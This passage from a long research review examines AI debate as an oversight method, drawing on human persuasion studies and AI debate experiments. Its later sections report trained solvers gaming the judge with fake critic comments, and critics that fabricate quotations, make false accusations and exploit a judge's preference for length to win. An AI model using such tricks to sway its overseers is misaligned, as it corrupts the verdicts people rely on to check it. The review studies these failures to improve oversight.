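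Long exchanges were much less successful than long replies. After about five rounds between the same two people, the challenger had almost no chance of earning a delta. Someone who hasn't changed their mind by then may be stubborn, or the challenger may have no good argument left. An AI debate that needs ten rounds to reach a checkable fact would need judges more patient than the people in these exchanges.

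Formal debates with audience votes are closer to the AI version. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studied 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, in which the audience votes before and after each debate and the side that gains more support wins. During the discussion, winners tended to pursue their opponents' points, while losers kept returning to their own. This fits Shah's view that attacking a claim can be more useful than explaining an alternative. But teams might also attack more when they have the stronger case or face weaker opponents.

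On another site, debate.org, readers vote on written debates. Durmus and Cardie (2018) found that readers' political and religious views predicted their votes better than the debaters' language did. Voters had no particular reason to be accurate. They also chose which debates to judge, so many votes probably came from people who already cared about the answer.

None of these datasets records which side was right. A delta shows that someone changed their mind, but the new opinion may be less accurate than the old one. Many Intelligence Squared motions concern values or predictions on which experts disagree. So the data can show that longer replies or more direct attacks tend to persuade people, but not that they move people toward the truth. If liars and honest speakers both benefit from attacking their opponents, teaching them to attack more may not change who wins. A researcher could select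 debates about settled facts and check whether voters moved toward the right answer.

### The Gish gallop

Duane Gish, an American creationist, made so many claims in his public debates that his opponents had time to answer only a few. In 1994 Eugenie Scott, who led an organization that defends the teaching of evolution, named this tactic the Gish gallop. Gish's claims resemble the distracting evidence in feature debate, except that his could be false.

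The tactic works if a claim takes less time to make than to refute. The programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it, which people often quote as Brandolini's law. Bastiat made a similar complaint about tariffs, but neither man measured the difference.

A refutation takes time to research and present, and effort to follow. Research can take a human fact-checker hours or days, while a capable AI debater may already know the answer. In AI debate, the length of each statement and the judge's attention are more important limits than research time.

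The scripts in the vaccine experiments give a rough idea of speaking time. The denier's argument that vaccines should be 100% safe takes about 110 words in English. The advocate's reply takes about 165, or 1.5 times as many, when it addresses both the facts and the denier's rhetorical technique. Schmid and Betsch found that either type of reply alone worked about as well as the two combined, so the true ratio may be lower. But they wrote both scripts, the reply didn't undo all the damage, and the denier never answered it. The scripts also cover only one exchange about an invented vaccine, so they can't establish a general ratio.

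The time it takes to refute a false claim limits how many an honest debater can answer. Suppose both sides have equal time and the liar spends all of it on new claims. The honest debater can answer two thirds of them if each refutation takes 1.5 times as long as the claim, but only a tenth if it takes ten times as long.

Preparation can reduce the work of rebuttal. Schmid and Betsch sort common arguments against vaccines into five topics, such as safety and trust, and five techniques, such as conspiracy theories and fake experts. An advocate who prepares an answer to each technique has only five answers to learn, however many claims deniers make. A single answer may also deal with several claims if they contain the same mistake. This wouldn't help much against a liar who invents a different mistake for each claim.

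The effect of an unanswered claim depends on the judge's rules. In American policy debate, a student competition, judges often treat unanswered arguments as conceded, and speakers talk extremely fast to fit in as many as possible. A Gish gallop would do very well under that rule. Under Shah's rule of a single line of attack, making 30 claims would only give the opponent more targets, as long as the liar's conclusion depends on all of them.

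The liar can avoid this by presenting the claims as 30 independent reasons for the same conclusion. Refuting any one of them then leaves the others intact, as with the ten weak studies. The honest debater could respond by showing that several randomly chosen claims are false. This would give the judge evidence about the rest, provided the liar can't influence which claims are checked.

Telling judges to distrust anyone who makes many claims quickly would hurt honest debaters too, just as distrusting long arguments would. A dishonest debater could call a true account of a housing shortage a Gish gallop, and a judge who knows little about housing might agree.

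## AI debates judged by people

The speakers in those experiments were people, and many of the arguments had no agreed right answer. A few researchers have come closer to AI debate by asking people to judge a dispute about a question they can't answer alone, then checking the verdicts against the truth. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported the newest of these studies, which covers five experiments with 507 people and uses debates written by an AI model.

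### Debates about ten discoveries

The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, planets around other stars, and mirror molecules (mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things). For each topic, Carro and colleagues wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. Participants first chose between two general beliefs about the topic, then chose the specific statement they thought was right and rated their confidence. In the main debate experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Each copy wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. It was instructed to win and never concede, and had no information about the judge's beliefs.

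One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest debater said the United States banned these flights over its territory in 1973, and that Concorde, which entered service in 1976, therefore lost its most profitable routes. The other debater said the government had only paid for research, which showed that the idea wasn't viable. "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," it wrote. Neither side could show the judge any proof, and participants had to agree not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had only one debater's word against the other's.

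The debates in this experiment pushed people toward the truth. Before the debates, 38 of the 92 people chose the true statement (41.3%), and afterwards 53 did (57.6%). A change this large would be rare if the debates had no effect (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. If those 23 had switched at random, about 13 or 14 of them would have switched to the true statement, because more people started out wrong.

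The final score of 53 out of 92 is less impressive than the gain, because tossing a coin would do at least as well about 9% of the time. This group also started unusually low. In two other experiments, people also answered before and after reading a debate, then discussed the question with other judges. Their answers from before the discussion make the evidence more complete.

| Experiment | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
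|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, then a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three combined | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The combined gain of ten points is probably a better estimate than the 16 points in the first row. 58.6% of 324 people is clearly better than chance.

Another 80 people took part in consultancies, each with a single adviser. Their accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. After debates, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. The gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, about nine points, is small enough to be due to chance. The study also had no double consultancy, so it can't isolate the effect of rebuttal.

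### Judges who began with the wrong belief

Hobbhahn was worried about judges who already believe the falsehood. In the debate-only experiment, 45 people held the false general belief about their topic. Nine of them (20%) chose the true specific statement before the debate, and 20 (44%) did afterwards. In a group this small, the rise could be due to chance, and most of these judges still sided with the liar. In every version of the experiment, at most 48% of the judges with a false general belief ended up right.

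This matters more for training than the average gain does. If a debater had been told that its judge held the false belief, it would have won 56% of these debates by defending the false statement.

Carro and colleagues also tried the 2018 suggestion of taking a majority vote. They formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Confidence was a useful guide here, since people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. Letting people talk for three to ten minutes did not make them more accurate (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but it did make them more confident.

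But voting helps mainly when judges make different mistakes. In groups where most members held the false general belief, the majority was right only 42% of the time after the debate, or 44% with weighted votes. Many people make the same mistake when they believe a popular falsehood, so a bigger jury may not help much with rent control.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, they might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.56% before the debate and 58.43% after. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transferred to the new question, because the final score was almost the same as in the debate-only experiment. Their own test doesn't support this, because 58.43% was not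 reliably different from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction). The margin of error on the comparison with the debate-only group runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could have transferred fully or not at all. The questions before and after the debate were also different, so the second may have been easier.

### Whether the false answers were the intuitive ones

Most of the false beliefs in this study are that something hasn't been achieved yet, such as that nobody has built a working quantum computer or confirmed a planet outside the solar system. People may well believe these things, but the honest debater can answer with a fact, such as that a laboratory produced 59 megajoules of fusion energy, without explaining how fusion works. Answering Hobbhahn's slogans usually takes some reasoning.

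The topic of black holes comes closest to his examples. The false belief, that nobody can photograph a black hole because no light escapes from it, fits in a sentence and follows from something many people know. To understand the truth, people also need to know that telescopes can record the glow of hot gas around the hole, with a dark patch in the middle. But in the published example for this topic, the debaters disagree about why no new image appeared in 2020. The true statement gives the pandemic as the reason, while the false one adds a lack of scientific progress. A debater can argue about that without explaining how a black hole is photographed.

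Carro and colleagues wrote each false statement to match the true one in detail and approximate length. In the published examples, the lengths match only loosely. The true statement about mirror molecules has 46 words and the false one 26, while for supersonic flight the counts are 16 and 27. The data are public, so someone could check whether judges did worse when the true statement was longer. With 100 pairs and about three human judges for each, the answer would be rough, and length is a poor measure of how hard a statement is to explain. The study therefore tests whether debate can correct a mistaken belief, but not whether it can do so when the truth is much more complex.

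### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI models that score lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tests. The table shows how often each model was right when nobody had told it what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
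| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started out equally accurate. GPT-5.2's later gain was statistically reliable (p = .044), but Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance (p = .068). The only other reliable change was a drop in Gemma's accuracy.

The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, presumably because of their training data, so a debate could improve their accuracy only a little. People started near 50% and had more room to improve. The three small models at the bottom of the table instead favored whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the honest debater's argument came first and 42% when it came second. The small models' losses are therefore weak evidence about whether falsehoods are persuasive.

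Other tests assigned AI judges either the true or the false general belief. When judges were assigned the false belief, debate lowered accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4 (13% to 8%) and GPT-5.2 (17% to 6%) but raised it for GPT-4o (18% to 27%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (4% to 20%). The judges were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some models may have just stayed in character, so these results are weak evidence about beliefs that are hard to change.

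Carro and colleagues then had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outnumbered judge switched answers 26% of the time when it was right and 18% of the time when it was wrong. Carro and colleagues think this could challenge the central claim of debate. But the difference may be due to chance, and it reversed in panels that mixed models. The central claim also depends on an opponent who gains by exposing a falsehood, and a discussion among judges has no such opponent.

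### Skeptics and COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people hold firmer opinions. They surveyed 650 Americans and recruited 68 of them as judges. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and half were skeptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether the drug hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in the hospital. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether the claim was true, and the judge could ask them questions. Both copies could cite web pages, including misinformation sites that supported the false side, but the judge couldn't read those pages. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

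| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped the skeptics as much as everyone else. But the skeptics had judged these claims almost as accurately as the others before the debates, so their general beliefs about COVID-19 hadn't misled them much. The study is therefore a weaker test than it appears of whether debate helps people with mistaken beliefs.

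Better evidence comes from judges who started out wrong about the claim itself. Debate led them to the right answer 62% of the time when they were less than 40% confident, but only 33% of the time when they were more than 70% confident. A judge who is sure that rent control ends shortages resembles the more confident group.

Having an opponent weakened both sides, but it weakened the liar much more. Among mainstream judges who started with the right answer, about 60% gave it up after hearing a lone liar in a consultancy, but only about 13% did so after a debate, where the liar faced an honest opponent. Among those who started with the wrong answer, 78% switched to the right one after hearing a lone honest adviser, compared with about 43% after a debate.

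The two groups of judges weren't quite comparable, though. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's ten-point advantage may come from better and more practiced judges.

The debaters rarely argued the way Shah recommends. Rahman and colleagues used two AI models to classify the debaters' methods. The most common was presenting conflicting evidence, in 67% of cases, while pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies appeared in only 7% or 8%. These categories don't match Shah's method exactly, but the percentages suggest that the judges mostly compared evidence and seldom saw a debater refute a claim by showing that one of its consequences was false. Debaters who looked for such consequences might do better.

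Both sides in this study argued about the same sentence, so neither had a longer statement to defend. Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o to remove claims whose false version would sound less convincing than the true one, or whose wording gave the answer away. This makes the contest fair, but the study didn't measure how hard each side's case was to explain. Some of the remaining claims are surprising, such as the claim that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms, but the study doesn't report separate results for them.

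### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Earlier researchers avoided the influence of judges' existing opinions by asking about a text that the judges hadn't read in full. In one of the first such studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text tried to write a convincing argument for a right or a wrong answer to a question about it. The judges saw one argument for each answer and tried to choose the right one, but the arguments didn't help them.

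That experiment allowed no replies, so the same group added a round of counterarguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that people did about as well without any arguments as with both rounds. This is direct evidence against the value of a single round of rebuttal, but one reply may not be enough to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check.

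Michael and colleagues allowed as many rounds as the judge wanted, and in their experiment judges were indeed more accurate with debate (84%) than with consultancy (74%). The experiment also relied heavily on verified quotations. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of exact quotations from the story. The software highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The average story had 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of it in each round.

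Suppose two debaters disagree about why a ship's captain turned back. The liar says the captain was afraid and quotes a line in which his hands are shaking. The honest debater quotes the next line, which says the heating had failed and there was ice on the controls. The judge hasn't read the story but knows that both lines are in it. A liar can choose misleading lines but can't invent any, and the opponent can always show what came before or after.

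The scoring gave judges a reason to be careful about when to stop. They gave a probability for each answer, and lost 0.15 points if they ended with 90% on the true one, 1 point at 50%, and 3.3 points at 10%. They also lost 0.05 points for each extra round. Even so, in 33% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could respond to their final reasoning. Hobbhahn predicted this kind of failure for judges who have to learn a new theory of physics, but these debates were about short stories.

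In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make this mistake less often. In consultancies, 52% of the errors happened because the consultant kept the relevant evidence from the judge, which a more skilled liar would presumably do better. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant and found no difference between debate and consultancy, possibly because GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at either deceiving or refuting. The comparison between human debate and consultancy is also imperfect because they added consultancy about four months after they started collecting debates.

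In this setting, at least, lying seems to have been more work than telling the truth. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, and Michael and colleagues had to hide the timing so that judges couldn't use it to spot the liar.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested AI debaters on the same kind of hidden story, which the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges were right up to 88% of the time. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate, the opposite of what Tyre expected. With hidden stories, the true answer may usually be the more persuasive one, because judges have no prior opinion about the characters and the opponent can quote the text.

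Judges in these two studies were well above the 70% accuracy in Rahman and colleagues' study and the 59% across Carro and colleagues' three groups. The judges in those later studies had opinions of their own and no verified quotations, but the studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most. In a debate about rent control, a debater could quote a city's housing register, but no single document contains the answer.

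The true answers about the stories weren't especially hard to explain either. Michael and colleagues left out questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle, so the honest debater usually had to combine several pieces of evidence, but the liar had to explain the same pieces away. They also chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story. That needn't mean the wrong answers were tempting, because each question had four possible answers, and someone guessing at random would be wrong three times out of four. Khan and colleagues and Parrish and colleagues also studied whether arguments help a reader, but didn't compare truths that are easy to explain with ones that are hard to explain.

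### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies varied how much harder the truth was to explain than the falsehood, so none directly tests Hobbhahn's claim. A direct test would have to separately vary how long it takes to explain the truth and how long it takes to show what is wrong with the falsehood. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations, all with short falsehoods.

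| Falsehood | Explaining the truth | Refuting the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China | Short: the wall is too narrow | Short: many highways are wider, and nobody can see those either |
| The Moon landings were fake, because shadows in the photographs point in different directions | Short: people went there and brought back rocks | Long: the judge has to understand perspective and uneven ground |
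| Summer is warm because Earth is closer to the sun | Long: the judge has to understand the tilt of Earth's axis and the angle of sunlight | Short: July is winter in Australia |
| New apartment towers raise rents, because rents on Mill Street rose after one opened | Long: the judge has to follow supply, demand and people moving between homes | Long: the judge has to consider what rents would have been without the tower |

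Tyre's argument about weak steps implies that judges will do worse on the seasons than on the Moon landings, because the honest debater has more to defend. Shah's argument implies the opposite, because the honest debater can win the dispute about the seasons by mentioning Australia. Both arguments imply that judges will have trouble with the Mill Street question.

The researchers could ask experts to write the shortest explanation and the shortest refutation they can, then test these on people who believe the falsehood. The measure should be the length of the shortest text that convinces, say, two thirds of them, rather than the researchers' own sense of what is long. Many people already know the answers to famous questions like these, so the real experiment would need less familiar ones. A survey beforehand would also have to find judges who believe the falsehood and others who have no opinion.

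In half the questions, the short, familiar answer should be the true one. For example, the honest debater could say that smoking causes lung cancer because smoke damages the lungs, while the liar gives a long account of a gene that causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Without such questions, judges could score well by always voting against the obvious answer, and the experimenters would mistake this habit for understanding.

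Each judge would see one question in one of four randomly assigned conditions: no arguments, consultancy, double consultancy or debate. The researchers should also vary the length of the debates. Carro and colleagues give each debater 300 words in total, but an honest debater who loses with 300 words and wins with 3,000 loses for a different reason than one who loses at both lengths.

If judges are right 70% of the time when the refutation is short and 60% when it is long, the experiment would need about 350 judges for each kind of refutation, or 700 in the debate condition alone, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same 700 judges could also be used to compare short and long explanations of the truth. The researchers could then run the questions again, letting each debater choose its own side and rewarding it only for winning, to see how often it picks a falsehood like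 the one about Mill Street.

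## AI judges, and what debaters argue when only winning is rewarded

No published experiment seems to have let trained debaters choose between a popular falsehood, like the one about Mill Street, and a truth that is hard to explain. But researchers have let AI debaters pick their own answers, choose whether to agree with an opponent, and learn from a judge's verdicts which arguments win. In most of these experiments, the judge was another AI model and the questions came from mathematics, programming or logic, where a judge has no strongly held belief to defend.

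### Agreeing with an opponent and admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their answers so that neither has to lie. The judge can also punish a debater for a misleading statement that the opponent exposes, even if the debate never settles the original question. But both debaters may still choose the same falsehood, as they did in the zoning example.

A debater may also answer that nobody can settle the question. Irving and colleagues would reward this answer only if the debater justifies it, since otherwise anyone could avoid a hard question by saying it can't be settled. In the vacation example, one debater might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. The other would then have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

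They give a more exact version for board games. Suppose the debate can cover 100 moves, and one debater says the game will take longer than that to decide. The two then play it out, with this debater trying to delay and the opponent trying to win quickly. If the opponent wins within 100 moves, the plea of ignorance fails. If not, the debater has shown that the answer depends on moves too far ahead for the debate to cover.

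Saying that the evidence is mixed might be the most accurate answer available about the minimum wage. It would be harder to justify about rent control, but it is short, familiar, and sounds fair, so a debater who expects to lose with a plain yes might try it. Irving and colleagues recognized that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything. Researchers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance all the time, but they might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't, if the opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

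Debaters can also admit uncertainty about part of an argument. When a case combines many weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that each debater state its confidence in each piece, so that the opponent can attack a piece only if that confidence is overstated. An honest debater with ten modest studies could then lose one without losing the debate. The judge still has to combine the stated confidences correctly, and Irving and colleagues warn that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

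### Declaring the lie first

A debater who may choose any answer can still be required to stick to it. The handwritten-digit game shows how much this requirement matters. When the classifier serving as judge was given four random pixels instead of six, it named the right digit 48.2% of the time. The table shows how often the honest debater won when the debaters chose the pixels.

| Who moved first | Liar could adapt | Liar named a digit first |
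|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |

A liar who has to name a digit in advance can still pick any of the nine false ones, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine worked. The liar loses only the chance to wait and see which false digit the revealed pixels favor. The honest debater also learns which digit to rule out. If the image shows a 4 and the liar has said 9, the honest debater can use both of its pixels where a 4 differs from a 9. If the liar hasn't named a digit, the same two pixels have to rule out all nine false digits.

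Declaring the lie also reduced the honest debater's advantage in going second, from about 17 points when the liar could adapt to about three when it couldn't.

A slogan is often too vague to count as a declared lie. The debater who said that rent control would solve the housing shortage hadn't defined "solve", and could change its meaning after the opponent objected. If the rules had required the debater to say at the start how many of the 10,000 households would find homes, and by when, the debater would have had less room to adapt. The digit game suggests that this requirement could matter more than any rule about length.

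Some lies worked even after the liar had declared them. Most involved a false 8 or 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them. The honest debater's best evidence that a 5 isn't an 8 would be a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules didn't allow blank spots to be shown.

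The debaters in this game were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. They played nearly as well as possible, so the results show which side the rules favor, but not what a language model would learn to say.

### Debaters that defend their own answers

Early experiments with language models usually assigned each debater a side. In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tried open debate, in which one debater defended its own answer. Judges accepted wrong answers less often in open debate than when a lone adviser chose what to argue for. But the debater defending its own answer argued for a false one only when it had made a mistake, so the result doesn't show how often a debater would choose a false answer in order to win.

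Another project from that year, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters to win debates on questions about stories that the judge, an AI model, couldn't read. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the project, reports that debate showed this pattern but consultancy did not. It also mentions an earlier AI judge that believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, although the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer in half the cases.

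The researchers behind that project hoped that models would get better at refuting arguments as fast as they got better at making them. The result supports this for hidden stories. But as Kenton and colleagues point out, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. Training could therefore change how the debaters argued but not which side they took.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both participants chose their own positions. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic (another copy of the same model) decided whether to agree before either of them argued. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. Working alone, the stronger models got 26% to 40% of the problems wrong.

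The table compares debate with a version in which the stronger model defended its answer without a critic. The second column shows the change in the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and wrong ones. The last two columns show how often, in the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Change with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, critic |
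|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +7 to +14 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +16 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1 point | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0 points | 67% | 53% |

Where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and accepted right ones about as often as before. The critic made no reliable difference for the last two pairs, where it was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Having a critic also seems to have made the judge in those pairs check answers less carefully. The gpt-oss judge, for example, mostly repeated what the critic had written instead of testing it. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

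Further rounds of rebuttal rarely changed the verdict. For the three pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the opening statements. Shah expected debate to help the judge as the debaters narrowed their dispute, but here one good objection was enough because of the type of question. A critic of a computer program can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can follow what happens, whereas an opponent of rent control can't offer a similar check.

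This experiment did not reward anyone for winning. The critics mostly erred by approving bad answers, and they rarely invented objections to good ones.

### What training did to the critic

Critics trained to win behave differently. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about two thirds of the competition-style problems on its own. The researchers trained one solver together with a critic, one without a critic, and one with an answer key in place of the judge.

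Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by adding fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. It did this in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all cases by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Training with a critic prevented most of this. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% with the answer key. The improvement from adding a critic was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas it later fell without a critic.

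Kenton and colleagues then came close to testing which side a debater chooses. They instructed the solver to give a wrong final answer, but still rewarded it for winning. At first the solver complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly, and it ended up about as accurate as a solver that had never been given it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that giving the right answer was the easier way to win.

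This is encouraging for Irving's central claim, but it doesn't refute Hobbhahn. The solver abandoned its instructions even without a critic, so rebuttal can't be the whole reason. An arbitrary wrong answer to a mathematics problem also has no popular appeal, and a judge who can solve most of the problems has little reason to prefer it. Many judges, however, would start out preferring the slogan about rent control.

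The critic changed in the opposite direction. Early in training, it often conceded that the solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even when it was instructed to put truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. About three quarters of the solutions were correct by then, so the critic was arguing for the false side in roughly three out of four debates.

The critic didn't usually win those debates. Some of its objections were fair, such as that the solver had skipped a step. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, and these sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. The critic did much better against a judge that Kenton and colleagues had weakened by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. It easily fooled this judge by making up quotations from the solution and falsely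 accusing the solver of misreading the question.

The rewards explain most of this. A solver can always try to win by being right, but a critic facing a correct solution can't, because it earns only what the solver loses and gets nothing for conceding. Irving and colleagues wanted a game in which nobody has to lie, but in this version the critic often has to lie to win. In preliminary tests, debates that allowed draws as a remedy did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

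When the judge was weak, letting the solver reply raised its accuracy almost to the level that a single criticism had produced with the ordinary judge. The replies were unpleasant to read, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Rebuttal can therefore improve the result of training even when neither side argues well.

Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favored. A separate test showed that the critic had learned to recognize wrong solutions reasonably well, but it learned to convince the judge much more slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to sway. Tyre worried about this gap between what is true and what persuades a judge, and here it slowed the critic down even though the critic was rewarded only for persuading the judge of the truth.

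Tricks may also spread from one kind of question to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical ability did. They suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a debater could learn a trick on the few questions where lying helps it win and then use it on the rest.

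Other training results from 2026 are less favorable. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another group in which the solver's answers improved, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long texts, and report misaligned incentives despite matching the rewards to the theory. Carro and colleagues call debate training promising but still list the exploitation of judges as an unsolved problem.

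### Judges that favor length

The most effective trick Kenton and colleagues found was for the critic to write more. In early experiments without word limits, the critic's objections grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. If the solver was about as accurate as in the later experiments, most of those wins were against correct solutions. They blame the judge's verbosity bias, a tendency to rate longer text more highly regardless of content. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same bias in AI judges that agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time. Those judges also favored answers in certain positions and their own answers.

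Tyre's argument about weak steps predicts that the side with more to explain will lose, but these judges rewarded the side that wrote more. That preference doesn't reliably protect complex truths, because a dishonest debater can write a long objection as easily as an honest one, and perhaps more easily if it doesn't have to check anything.

Limiting the critic's length may also bring back the original problem of simple false explanations beating complex true ones. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words so that it couldn't win by length. The advocate's full reply in the vaccine experiments, at about 165 words, would have exceeded all three limits. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic can't always explain a subtle mistake within these limits, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. The solver's first answer had no such limit, so a long true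 solution was still possible, but an honest critic had to shorten a complicated refutation or leave it out.

The right word limit has to be found by trial and error. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the solver stayed accurate.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways to protect the judge without a critic. In one, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one. The solver learned to exploit this comparison faster than it had learned to exploit verdicts on a single solution. Two rival answers therefore protected the judge less than one answer with a critic did, which is some evidence that rebuttal helps beyond letting the judge hear both sides.

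The other was to make the solver divide its solution into short, numbered steps. Many people would probably suggest this for a complex true explanation, because the judge could check one small step at a time. But the solver's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. Kenton and colleagues think the format may have distracted the model from the mathematics. The method could still help human judges, who may need the help more.

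### Persuaders with no opponent

Length seems to help with human audiences too, provided that it carries information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarizes large experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and others published in 2025. In those experiments, putting more factual material in an AI model's messages did more to persuade people than using a larger model or tailoring the messages to the reader. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

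*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models moved them about 14 points further toward the position than a conversation about something else did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them about eight points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent hours preparing.

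The AI models wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but left the AI four points ahead. The gap disappeared when the AI had to write short messages at human speed, and its average number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

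Across the groups of people and AI models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

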